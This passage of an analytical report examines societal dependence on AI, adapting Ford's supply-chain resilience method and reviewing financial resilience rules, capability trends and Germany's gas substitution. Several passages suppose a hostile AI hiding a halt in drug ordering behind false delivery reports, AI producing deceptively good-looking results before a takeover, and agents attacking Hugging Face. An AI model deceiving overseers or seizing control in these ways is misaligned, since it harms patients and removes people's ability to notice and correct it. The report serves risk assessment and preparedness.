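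These arguments suggest that the value of extra time depends on how it is used. Ten more years would help a country that installed mechanical stops and trained standby crews, but would harm one that dismissed the crews it had. The disagreement is about which of these competition encourages. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the market to favour well-controlled AI because errors are expensive, which is plausible for errors that happen every week. But a water company might need a standby crew only once in thirty years, and it would have to pay the crew every month while most of the benefit went to the city. Few companies would keep such a crew unless the law made their competitors do the same, so extra time helps most when governments use it to change the rules.

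### Whether institutions would fight back

A common reply to all these arguments is that people neglect hypothetical dangers but respond fiercely to real attacks. Before September 11, 2001, few people took airport security seriously. Afterwards, the US government built an enormous system of screening and surveillance, which some critics think went too far. Governments also spend far more on defence than anyone has spent on AI safety, so they would have plenty of money to redirect. If this is right, the first serious attack would stop a gradual slide into disempowerment.

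An attack might make people try much harder to respond. This is a strong objection to the spiral, which assumes that their capacity to respond only falls as the threat grows. In the numerical example, if people tripled their basic effort from 10 units a month to 30, the point of no return would move from 50 units to 150.

But the September 11 attacks, which killed nearly 3,000 people, left the government, the armed forces and most of the country's infrastructure working. The officials who responded had telephones, staff and money. After a correlated automation failure, officials might have none of these. Some people who expect a fierce response to a gradual threat say they worry more about a single sudden blow. Fear could also increase dependence, because a frightened government might respond to one AI's attack by giving another AI more power. Christiano argues that if AI systems became more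 sophisticated than people, the defences against them would have to be automated too, and those defences might start seeking influence themselves.

Carl Shulman, who debated the scenario with Christiano, has a different reason to doubt a long decline. If people have AI that is fairly well aligned, he expects them to use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the damage. If they have lost the power to do that, he expects them to lose nearly everything. He can also imagine a mixed result in which AI systems take over the United States and China while Japan keeps control of its AI. Christiano agrees that the period between losing the ability to steer society and an open takeover could be brief, and guesses it might last roughly a year. If AI systems had learned to produce results that looked good to people, much of that year might seem normal, and the attack that was expected to alert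 everyone would come only at the end.

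## Measuring how much time there is

Christiano's guess of about a year is for a whole society, and nobody can test it. It is easier to ask whether a particular function, such as a hospital's drug supply, could survive the loss of its AI. Carmakers face a similar question when a supplier's factory floods, and one carmaker has tried to answer it for thousands of sites.

### The study at Ford

*Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain* (Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) describes a three-year project between MIT and Ford. Ford built about six million vehicles a year from 35 billion parts, and its direct suppliers ran about 4,400 sites. In 2011, floods in Thailand disrupted a company that supplied one of those suppliers, and Ford had to stop making one of its most profitable product lines worldwide.

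Companies usually prepare for such events by estimating how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. Ford's managers thought this would take two or three years for all the direct suppliers' sites, and that the results would be out of date by then. People are also bad at estimating the probability of rare events. Simchi-Levi and colleagues therefore worked out what would happen if a site stopped for any reason, without estimating how likely that was. They argued that, whatever the cause, the damage often depends on how long the site is out of action, and the company often has the same options.

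The method uses two lengths of time. *Time to recover* is how long a site takes to return to full operation after a disruption. *Time to survive* is the longest the whole system can run without loss while that site is down.

The researchers first mapped the network, including which sites supplied which plants, how much stock there was, and Ford's profit on each vehicle. They removed one site from the map for as long as the site would need to recover. A program calculated Ford's best response, which might be to move stock around, buy more from another supplier, or idle the plants where a stoppage would cost least. The researchers recorded the remaining loss, put the site back, and removed the next one.

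In the simplest version of the model, the program minimises

Σ *f*ⱼ*l*ⱼ

where *l*ⱼ is the number of vehicles of type *j* that customers want but Ford can't supply, and *f*ⱼ is the profit on each. Production, stock and the shortfall must together cover demand for the whole recovery time, and no plant can exceed its capacity. To find the time to survive, the researchers allowed no shortfall and had the program look for the longest disruption that Ford could still withstand.

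For a single product, this reduces to a short formula. If customers want *d* units a day, the remaining sources can make *c* a day, and there are *s* units in stock, then the stock shrinks by *d* − *c* each day, so

time to survive = *s* / (*d* − *c*)

Suppose customers want 100 units a day and there are 600 in stock. With no other source, the stock lasts 6 days. If another supplier can provide 50 units a day, the stock lasts 12 days. A partial substitute can therefore add a lot of time even if it could never replace the lost site.

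### What the researchers found

Of the 4,534 sites in the analysis, Ford could have lost any one of 2,773 (61 per cent) for the site's full recovery time without losing any sales. But losing any one of 408 sites (9 per cent) would have had a very high impact. Many suppliers had a time to survive of less than a week. The researchers disguised Ford's data before publishing it, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact figures.

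Some of the largest exposures were in cheap parts. One was a sensor that Ford's buyers had given little attention because they spent so little on it. Meanwhile, Ford was monitoring more than 400 sites whose loss would hardly have mattered. An organisation that ranked its AI systems by price could make the same mistake. A hospital might watch its expensive diagnostic AI closely and overlook a small program that matches drug codes to orders, even though the hospital could go longer without the diagnostic AI than without the program.

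Suppliers also tended to underestimate their recovery times. Simchi-Levi explains in The Conference Board's *Find the Weak Link in Your Supply Chain* that they knew a manufacturer would not accept a long one. His team therefore added time to survive, which Ford could calculate without the supplier's estimate. Some sites had a time to survive of more than 50 weeks, so a 30 per cent error in their recovery time made very little difference. Others had only a few days, so Ford needed to question their estimates closely. A company selling AI to hospitals would have a similar reason to be optimistic, and so would a hospital manager telling a regulator how quickly the wards could go back to paper.

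Recovering from an interruption can take far longer than the interruption itself. In Purdue University's *Predicting the Path to Supply-Chain Recovery* (2026), Simchi-Levi recalls that a project with the parts maker Denso found that a semiconductor wafer plant could need six to twelve months to recover from a 10-day stoppage.

The Ford model assumes that the company finds the best response, and it leaves out the cost of rerouting materials and changing over factories. Real managers in a crisis would probably do worse, so actual losses are likely to be higher than the model's estimates.

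### From a carmaker to a society

At Ford, a site posed no risk if its time to survive was longer than its time to recover. Applying this rule to a whole society is an extension that the Ford researchers did not make. It replaces sites with functions, and it has to allow for the possibility that people see the danger coming:

margin = time to survive + usable warning − time to recover

Time to recover now includes the time people take to notice the failure and decide what to do. Usable warning is the time before the failure in which those responsible know of the danger and act on it. If the margin is negative, the function fails. *Identifying Risk Exposure in a Global Retail Supply Chain* (Xu, 2021) is a partial precedent for a single figure of this kind. It used both Ford times to study a retailer and compared the vulnerability of the retailer's sites by their "risk exposure time".

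Suppose an AI orders all of a hospital's drugs and dressings. In this example, with invented numbers, the hospital has 10 days of stock, and its staff could restore ordering by hand in 7 days. If the AI stops without warning, the margin is 10 + 0 − 7 = +3 days.

Now suppose the staff who could do this are gone. Managers have to train replacements and rebuild the lists of suppliers, so recovery takes 21 days and the margin is 10 + 0 − 21 = −11. The hospital has no more AI than before and the same amount of stock, but it would now go 11 days without supplies.

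Fourteen days of usable warning would raise the margin to 10 + 14 − 21 = +3, because managers could start training people before the AI stopped. If they spent those two weeks arguing about whether the warning was genuine, none of it would be usable and the margin would still be −11. Keeping a few of the old clerks would also help. If they could place half the orders by telephone, the stock would last 20 days instead of 10, and the margin would be −1 with no warning.

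The formula counts a day of warning as a day of recovery. This is right for work that can begin early, such as training, but not for work that can begin only after the AI has stopped, such as checking which of its last orders went through. The margin also measures only time, so eleven days without drugs, which would kill patients, counts the same as eleven days without parking permits, which would merely annoy people.

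An early warning may also make little difference. In February 2020, Simchi-Levi and a colleague used the Ford measures to predict that the pandemic would force thousands of factories in the United States and Europe to slow down or close in mid-March. According to Purdue University, the press reported widespread shutdowns in the week of 16 March. Some factories closed that week to protect their workers from infection, so the prediction may look more accurate than it was. But the warning had been public for weeks and the factories still closed, because managers either ignored it or could do little in the time they had.

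For a takeover, the margin matters mainly because it helps determine how much harm a shutdown would do. With a margin of +3, the hospital's managers can shut down a suspicious ordering system and turn it back on if they were wrong, but with a margin of −11, they would cause a shortage by acting on a suspicion. Averaging margins across functions would hide this problem, because one vital function with a negative margin might be enough to make people hesitate to shut AI down.

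### Impact tolerances

Financial regulators already require something similar. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Operational resilience*, which applies to British banks and insurers, defines an *impact tolerance* as the maximum tolerable disruption to an important service, measured in time and by any other relevant measure. If a bank judged that losing a service for five days would put the country's financial stability at risk, it would set its tolerance at no more than five days. As in the Ford study, firms must assume that the disruption will happen, regardless of its cause or probability. They must map the people, processes, technology, facilities and information behind each service, then test whether they could stay within the tolerance in "severe but plausible" scenarios. They had until 31 March 2025 to become able to stay within it.

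An impact tolerance allows for some loss, unlike a time to survive, which ends with the first loss. If a bank's payments stopped as soon as its software failed, its time to survive would be zero, but it might still tolerate a day's outage. Subtracting the recovery time from the tolerance would give the margin before serious harm. That margin may be the more useful figure for public services that people can do without for a while.

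The Prudential Regulation Authority accepts that some firms could not stay within their tolerances if power, transport or telecommunications failed. It also accepts rapid technological change as a possible reason for falling short, because firms may need time to improve their resilience. This is fair to an individual bank, but a society would most need its banks to have a fallback when AI is spreading rapidly.

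The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act sets more detailed requirements for financial firms. They must identify every process that depends on an outside technology provider, set recovery time objectives for each function, and test their continuity plans at least once a year. All but the smallest firms must include a switch to backup systems in these tests. Before signing a contract for a critical function, firms must consider whether the provider would be easy to replace. They also need a tested plan for moving the work to another provider or back in-house.

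The duty to plan an exit almost requires a manual fallback, but a firm could meet it by planning to move to another company's AI. The act also requires contracts for critical functions to include a transition period, during which the old provider keeps the service running. This would help a bank in a dispute with its supplier, but not one that had to shut out a hostile AI within hours.

Regulators have also begun to oversee some of the suppliers directly. The British rules have applied to Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle since 13 July 2026, and the European Union has designated 19 providers under its own act (National Law Review, *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*, 2026). The British total rose to nine in November (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). Oversight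 may make a supplier less likely to fail, but it doesn't give a bank that can't work without that supplier any more time to recover.

### Exercises in running without AI

The British and European rules cover AI along with other technology, and neither specifically requires a firm to show that it can work without AI. In January 2026, a committee of British MPs found that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority ran no stress tests specific to AI (Regulation Tomorrow, *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*, 2026). In April, the Bank's deputy governor rejected the charge that the Bank was waiting to see what happened, and wrote that it was working to include AI scenarios in its cyber and operational tests (Breeden, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, 2026). A joint taskforce of firms and authorities had already published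 two scenarios for firms to use.

Both scenarios are about attackers who use AI, so a bank could pass them without learning whether it could manage for a week without its own AI. Breeden also reported that financial firms did not yet appear to use advanced AI in ways that would endanger the whole system, though the risks could grow rapidly. If she is right, this is a good time to test fallbacks, because many of the people who did the work before AI should still be at these firms.

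Some private exercises come closer. Holland & Knight's *AI Interrupted* (2026) announced a three-hour online exercise for 2 April 2026, in which companies would work through a disruption involving AI and identify what they depended on AI for. Protiviti's *SIFMA's Quantum Dawn VIII After-Action Report* describes a much larger exercise for the financial industry, in which over 1,000 participants faced a hurricane, a severed transatlantic cable, a failure of market infrastructure and a cyberattack all at once. The scenario it outlines does not include the loss of AI.

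In a tabletop exercise, people discuss what they would do while their real systems keep running. They may discover that nobody knows who has the authority to shut an AI down, but they can't find out whether four clerks can place 400 orders a day. Only a real switch-off would show this, and it might itself cause a shortage. The Prudential Regulation Authority allows tests on live systems but says they should not pose a material risk of disruption. A hospital could reduce the danger by ordering by hand for one ward for a week, with the AI ready to take over again.

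We can learn more about usable warning from discussion exercises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each one, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used a powerful AI model to launch cyberattacks. The officials had the information, but much of the warning was not usable. They had no agreed threshold for calling the attacks a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They considered it a high priority to agree on thresholds in advance. Similarly, participants in the *Infinite Potential* exercises on a fictional robot insurgency (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) wanted a detailed response plan before the crisis began.

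AI may also reduce the warning time available. UK Finance (2026), a trade body, notes that the Bank of England's July report raised the possibility that advanced AI would leave firms less time to fix weaknesses in their software.

### Hostile operation

The Ford method can ignore causes because a fire and a flood that disrupt supply for the same length of time do much the same damage. This assumption does not hold in hostile operation. Suppose the hospital still has its experienced staff and 10 days of stock, but the AI stops ordering and keeps reporting that deliveries are on their way. The staff notice on the eighth day and then need 7 days to restore ordering by hand. Time to recover is therefore 15 days, and the margin falls from +3 days to −5.

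The formula can represent this case, but nobody could have filled in the numbers beforehand, because nobody knows how long an AI could hide what it was doing. The other figures might also be wrong, because the hospital probably gets its stock count from the same ordering system, and a hostile AI could corrupt the supplier list the clerks would need. Margins calculated for an ordinary breakdown are therefore likely to be too high if the AI is hostile, by an amount that is hard to estimate.

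Financial rules deal with a milder version of the problem. The Prudential Regulation Authority counts a service as outside its tolerance if it keeps running without adequate integrity, and recognises that carrying on can do more harm than stopping. The European Union requires firms to restore backups on systems physically and logically separate from the original. These precautions would help people recover only after they had found the problem.

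A problem may also be invisible to any single organisation, so every bank might report a comfortable margin while the problem grew. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a workshop that contrasted two ways trouble could spread through finance. An outage at a provider could affect many firms within minutes, and everyone would notice. But if several firms' AI systems made related errors, the damage might build up gradually and become apparent only when someone compared the firms.

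### Functions nobody has mapped

People can calculate a margin only for functions they know about. Ford had good records of its direct suppliers but knew much less about their suppliers, and the 2011 stoppage began with one of those indirect suppliers. Governments may know even less about their countries' use of AI. In exercises run by Shamir and colleagues, national agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed critical infrastructure was to AI-enabled attacks, so they could not decide what to protect first.

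Some uses of AI would be hard to find even with a thorough search. A pharmacist might check doses with a chatbot that the hospital never bought, or a supplier might add AI to its software in a routine update. The European act requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts, which would reveal some of these uses, but the act doesn't cover hospitals or water companies.

Ford did not need detailed information about every supplier, because it could first look for the sites with a short time to survive and then investigate those. A government could do the same by asking each port, hospital and water company how long it could run without each of its computer systems, and following up wherever the answer was a few days. Like Ford's analysis, the answers would cover only one loss at a time, so they could miss that a backup able to rescue one hospital might be useless if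 fifty needed it. They would also go out of date. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects firms to update their maps at least once a year, or sooner after a significant change, but a hospital that let its ordering clerks go one by one might never notice a change significant enough to report.

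## How fast dependence grows and whether anyone would notice

The hospital in the drug-ordering example could lose its margin gradually. Suppose that staff could restore ordering by hand in 7 days when the hospital first installs the system, and that staff departures add 2 days to that time each year. With 10 days of stock and no warning, the margin starts at 3 days and reaches zero after 18 months, even if the AI never improves.

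Dependence therefore involves three speeds. The first is capability, or how quickly the range of jobs AI systems could do expands. The second is adoption, or how quickly people actually hand work over. The third is the loss of alternatives, or how quickly the older ways of doing the work disappear as staff leave, skills fade and suppliers close. Capability gets the most attention, but a hospital's margin doesn't change on the day a laboratory releases a better model.

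### How fast capability is growing

The best-known measure of capability comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its researchers give each model more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and time skilled people on most of the same tasks. They then fit a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them.

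*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces the growth in the length of tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. It rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

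The horizon's doubling time depends partly on which tasks METR uses. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, whereas its older set of tasks had given 165 days. The horizon would grow about 4.6-fold in a year if it doubled every 165 days, about 6.9-fold if every 131 days, and tenfold if every 3.6 months.

The longest measurements are the least reliable. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Even for Claude Opus 4.6, the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee explains that the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving little evidence of where its abilities ended. At one doubling every four months, progress from the low end of that interval to the high end would take about fifteen months. Longer tasks should help, though Kinniment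 and colleagues warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

A steady doubling time may not mean steady progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes it risky to use the chart to predict when AI will be able to do a particular job.

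### From tests to real work

Succeeding half the time is a low standard for most jobs. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a chart of 50% success doesn't address reliable performance at all. A simple version of METR's curve shows how much this could matter. If *h* is the 50% horizon, the probability of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

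where *β* describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of 4 hours. If its 50% horizon was about 16 hours, *β* is about 1. The same curve would then predict 99% success only on tasks of about 10 minutes.

That last figure is an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones. It does expect horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, which makes it possible to express the shortfall in time. If one horizon is *g* times another, and both double every *D* months, the shorter one is

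*D* log₂ *g*

months behind. With a doubling time of four months, the 99% horizon would need a little over two years to reach 16 hours. A hospital that waited until an AI could order drugs with 99% reliability would be working to a much later date than the headline figure suggests.

Real work is also messier than the tests. METR's tasks have clear instructions and a result that a program can check, and its human testers are more like new contractors than people who know the organisation. In the November update, METR tried tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

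OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's own agents succeed at real research tasks. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. With *β* at 1, a model with a 40-hour horizon should complete about 93 per cent of three-hour tasks, roughly twice the October rate for two-to-four-hour tasks. The comparison is rough, because the tasks were different and OpenAI's researchers were not all using the same model. The researchers may also have begun to hand over different kinds of work, so the rise since March may not be due to capability alone.

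Naam looked at 80 per cent success instead. He puts the horizon on real work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. If performance on real work improved as fast as benchmark scores, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about twenty months. Naam thinks the delay is longer and growing, because OpenAI's horizon on real work rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict. That evidence covers only four months at one company, but it comes from work people needed done.

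### What slow adoption buys

Even a reliable system doesn't create dependence until an organisation reorganises its work around it, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect that reorganisation to be slow. A hospital can subscribe to a new model in an afternoon, but it then has to connect the model to its stock records, decide who is responsible for a wrong order, and change the clerks' jobs. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, a Faster, Please! piece written after the Mythos result, argued that a new record would not by itself persuade American companies to hand over control.

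This delay gives society more time than the capability figures suggest. If the horizon grows eightfold in a year but the hospital is still negotiating a contract when the year ends, no AI controls its supplies and its clerks can still order by hand. The hospital could also use the year to write down its procedures and decide which clerks to keep.

Adoption can be much faster where people build the AI themselves. The median OpenAI researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October, 62 per cent more than in September. September may have been unusually low, because OpenAI paused tool use by its most capable models. But the longer trend is also steep. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that each researcher was running agents for the equivalent of 5.7 working days per calendar day, eleven times as much as in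 May. Programmers can test an agent's code and discard it if it fails, but a hospital can't try out a drug order that way. OpenAI is therefore better evidence of how fast adoption could go than of how fast it is going elsewhere.

Several things could close the gap between capability and adoption. More reliable AI would remove one of the main reasons to have a person check its work. Agents might also take over the tedious work of connecting AI to old software, which would shorten the most expensive part of adoption. And an organization may have to go through the slow process of adoption only once. For example, a hospital might spend two years deciding to trust an AI, connecting it to the ordering system and giving it permission to buy. The supplier can then replace the model with a much more capable one in a routine update, and the hospital might not reconsider whether to trust it.

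AI could also speed up its own development. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times and attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty. Naam, who is more doubtful, says much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. If METR is right, models will be ready for more jobs sooner, but hospitals will take just as long to train a clerk.

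Society could lose its alternatives to AI quickly or slowly, regardless of how fast it adopts AI. A company might use AI for a decade and keep everyone who knows the old method, or it might dismiss them all the week it installs the system. Slow adoption helps most when people keep using the old method until the new one has proved reliable.

### When access to AI stops

The direct way to measure dependence is to see what happens when people lose their AI. OpenAI posed this as a hypothetical, asking 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its people, according to a Russian report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

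A team of ten that made the second trade would keep six people with agents rather than ten without. If output is proportional to headcount, each person with agents must be worth at least 1.67 people without them. Taking the agents away from the full team would cut its output by about 40 per cent. This would be a severe loss, but all ten people would still be there and the research would continue.

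Now suppose the team really did give up four people. Six people with agents would produce about as much as the original ten did without them, so a manager might see no harm in the trade. But if the agents then disappeared, six people would be left to do work that once took ten, and the team would have to recruit before it could recover. The agents would be no more capable than if all ten people had stayed, and losing the agents would reduce output by the same percentage. However, the team would have lost some of its ability to work without agents, and a manager could not have seen this from its output figures.

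The survey is a more direct measure of how much people value agents than of how well they could manage without them. Nobody actually had to give up a colleague, and people who use a tool every day may exaggerate how hard it would be to work without it, or may have forgotten how they used to work. Infobae describes a smaller poll in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024. Since that engineer still had an older AI, the poll can't show how the researchers would cope without any AI.

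Real withdrawals of AI test different things depending on how long they last and what remains available. Most users can wait out an hour-long outage, so a calm response shows that their time to survive is longer than an hour but shows little about their time to recover. A longer outage at one provider tests whether users can switch to another, but not whether they could work without AI, because the other provider's AI is still running.

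The withdrawal of a new model is an even gentler test. Users who lost Claude Fable 5 when it was suspended after its launch in 2026 had not had years to dismiss staff or forget older tools. OpenAI's September pause was different because the developer itself restricted what its best models could do. It showed that a company with a strong commercial interest in its AI can still decide to hold it back. But a pause on one company's most capable models leaves older models and other companies' products available, so it is more like losing a preferred supplier than losing AI altogether.

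A test of dependence would have to remove those substitutes too, and last long enough for the stock to run out and the staff to lose patience. Few organisations would choose to run such a test while the service was working well.

### How long trouble can stay hidden

The slow growth of dependence helps people only if they notice it, and they may be slow to learn even of a specific incident. In a 2026 case involving OpenAI and Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare's online portal was accessed on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August, and the government received a report on 10 September.

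The whole delay was 84 days. OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to find out, depending on the day in August, and the report came 10 to 40 days after that. Better monitoring could have shortened the first delay, but the second depended on what people did with information they already had. The Australian government had no usable warning until the report. If the access had interfered with the supplies of a hospital with 10 days of stock, the hospital would have run out weeks before anyone at OpenAI knew there was a problem.

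One case can't show how long detection usually takes. This one was also eventually discovered, and an average of discovered incidents leaves out those still hidden. Detection times from known incidents are therefore likely to underestimate how long it would take to notice a hostile AI that is trying to hide.

Outsiders also have trouble seeing how capable the newest systems are. METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a model and doesn't test every release. Its Anthropic study used results from models the company had not yet released, but Infobae reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. A government preparing for next year's AI would know that progress had probably accelerated but could not check why.

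### Why good service hides dependence

Dependence is harder to see than an incident because there is nothing to report while the service works. A manager at a hospital where an AI orders the drugs checks whether they arrive, what they cost and how many orders contain mistakes. If the AI works well, these checks don't show whether staff could take over the ordering at short notice.

Probability theory makes the point exactly. Let *F* mean that the hospital has a working fallback and *G* that it has had a good year of service. If a good year is equally likely with or without the fallback, then

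*P*(*F* | *G*) = *P*(*F*)

and the good year is no evidence either way. A manager who was 60 per cent sure of the fallback in January should still be 60 per cent sure in December, or less if clerks have left in the meantime. In practice, a run of good years tends to make people more confident in the whole arrangement, including the part they have not used.

The loss can look like success in ordinary accounts. When a clerk leaves and the hospital doesn't replace her, its wage bill falls and its output per employee rises. The hospital would also take longer to recover, but no monthly report shows this. Energy supplies can have the same weakness, as Europe discovered after failing to notice Gazprom withholding gas in 2021.

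Growing dependence can also be harder to notice because of the kind of work people hand over. OpenAI's agents succeed at 79 per cent of the jobs in which they monitor the training of other models, compared with 25 per cent of those in which they write code to run those models. Researchers are likely to hand over monitoring early because it is tedious and the agents are good at it. But someone has to catch the one case in five where the agent fails, and a person who no longer watches training runs may gradually forget what a normal one looks like.

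People who do notice may still wait. Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, argue that those whose jobs AI has not yet affected underestimate how soon it will affect them, so they give little help to those already losing work. In their model, joining a united movement costs each member *c* now. Winning brings a benefit *b* in every later period, which people discount at a rate *r*. If unity would raise the chance of winning from *q*₀ to *q*₁, joining is worthwhile when

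(*q*₁ − *q*₀) × *b* / (*e*^*r* − 1) > *c*

Suppose the yearly benefit equals what a person gives up by joining. Someone with a discount rate of 5 per cent would join if unity raised the chance of winning by just over 5 percentage points, while someone with a rate of 50 per cent would need an increase of about 65 points. Somebody who thinks the threat is weak may also believe the movement will win without them, and so see little gain from joining.

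Park and Tegmark's main example is digital art. In 2022 some artists wanted to act against image generators immediately, while others thought the threat was exaggerated and decided to wait. By July 2023 the images were so much better that, in their view, many artists had lost their income indefinitely and had probably missed chances to respond. They illustrate this with a few pictures and social media posts, and they call their historical evidence preliminary. The example is also about livelihoods, and the artists who waited could at least see the images improving, whereas a hospital's patients can't see how many clerks are left.

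People can respond faster when a problem is visible. OpenAI's documented work on safety and alignment grew by 77 per cent between January and September 2026, and the company says the growth picked up significantly after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, though some of the increase came before the attack. A fallback that disappears gradually is unlikely to cause such a visible incident until somebody needs it.

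A hospital could still watch for the loss of skill directly by counting the people who have placed a full day's drug orders without AI in the past year. That number would start to fall as soon as the system took over, long before a shortage. To keep it from reaching zero, the hospital would have to let people practise.

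## How quickly an economy finds substitutes

People who lose an input don't always go back to the old method. They may buy from someone else, use a different material, or stop making a product and import it. A hospital that had let its ordering clerks go and then lost its AI could buy another company's software or ask a neighbouring hospital to place its orders. If economies find substitutes quickly, losing AI might do much less harm than its users expect. The best-measured evidence for the resilience view on this point comes from Germany, which lost its largest supply of natural gas in 2022.

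### Germany without Russian gas

In 2021, Germany bought about 55 per cent of its gas from Russia and had no terminal where ships could unload liquefied gas. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germans debated whether their economy could withstand an immediate stop to Russian imports. On 7 March, a group of economists estimated that it would make output 1 to 3 per cent lower in the first year than it would otherwise have been. Studies funded by trade unions and business associations predicted losses of 6 to 12 per cent. The head of the chemical company BASF asked whether Germans wanted to destroy their entire economy. Chancellor Olaf Scholz called it "irresponsible" to rely on mathematical models, and his government kept buying Russian gas.

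Russia ended the debate by cutting off the gas itself. It reduced the flow through Nord Stream 1, the pipeline that ran directly to Germany, to 40 per cent in June and then to about 20 per cent, before stopping it completely on 31 August. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) compared the forecasts with what happened. Moll and Schularick had helped write the March estimate, so they were partly assessing their own forecast.

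Between July 2022 and March 2023, Germany lost Russian gas equal to 41 per cent of its usual consumption, and it put another 10 per cent into storage. It covered this by buying more gas from other countries, equal to 33 per cent of usual consumption, and by using about 20 per cent less. Nearly half of the extra gas came from Norway. Much of the rest was liquefied gas, which arrived mainly through terminals in neighbouring countries. Germany hurried to build its own terminals, but the first opened only in mid-December, and they supplied 3 per cent of usual consumption.

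Industry cut its gas use by 26 per cent and households cut theirs by 17 per cent. Output grew by nearly 2 per cent in 2022, though it shrank by 0.4 per cent in the last quarter and then stagnated.

Production in Germany's energy-intensive industries fell by almost 20 per cent, but the rest of industry declined only slightly. There was no cascade of the kind many Germans had feared, in which a shortage of gas would stop the production of glass, then of bottles, then of medicines. For example, BASF made much less ammonia at its main German site, but the factories that needed ammonia could still get it because the company brought it in from its plants abroad, including one in the United States, where gas was cheaper.

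### Why a little substitution helps so much

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the *elasticity of substitution*, *σ*. If gas becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to other inputs, firms use about *σ* per cent less gas relative to those inputs. At *σ* = 0, they can't replace any of it. At *σ* = 0.05, if the price of gas doubled, firms would cut their relative use of it by only about 3 per cent.

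Moll and colleagues illustrate their argument by treating the whole economy as a single producer that combines gas with everything else, such as labour and capital. If output before the cut is 1, their production function becomes

*Y* = [*α* × *g*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) + (1 − *α*)]^(*σ*/(*σ*−1))

where *g* is the share of the gas that is left and *α* is the share of spending that goes on gas, about 1 per cent in Germany. The supply of everything else stays the same.

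At *σ* = 0, a 20 per cent cut in the gas supply reduces output by 20 per cent, even though gas is only 1 per cent of spending. Every product needs a fixed amount of gas, so a fifth of the workers and machines would have nothing to do. At *σ* = 0.05, the same cut reduces output by only 2.7 per cent. The other inputs are worth 99 times as much as the gas, so it is worth using some of them to save gas, even inefficiently. A factory could profitably pay someone to patch leaking steam pipes all day if the gas this saved kept a production line running.

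Spending on gas is a rough check on the theory. If gas were nearly impossible to replace, buyers would bid its price up enormously, and it would take a much larger share of national spending. Moll and colleagues estimate the percentage loss in spending power by averaging gas's old and new shares of spending and multiplying by the change in the logarithm of gas imports. If imports fell by 30 per cent and the share rose from 1.2 to 4.8 per cent, the average share would be 3 per cent and the loss about 1 per cent. The actual share rose from around 1 to around 4 per cent, close to the assumed rise, so the estimate was realistic.

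### Larger cuts

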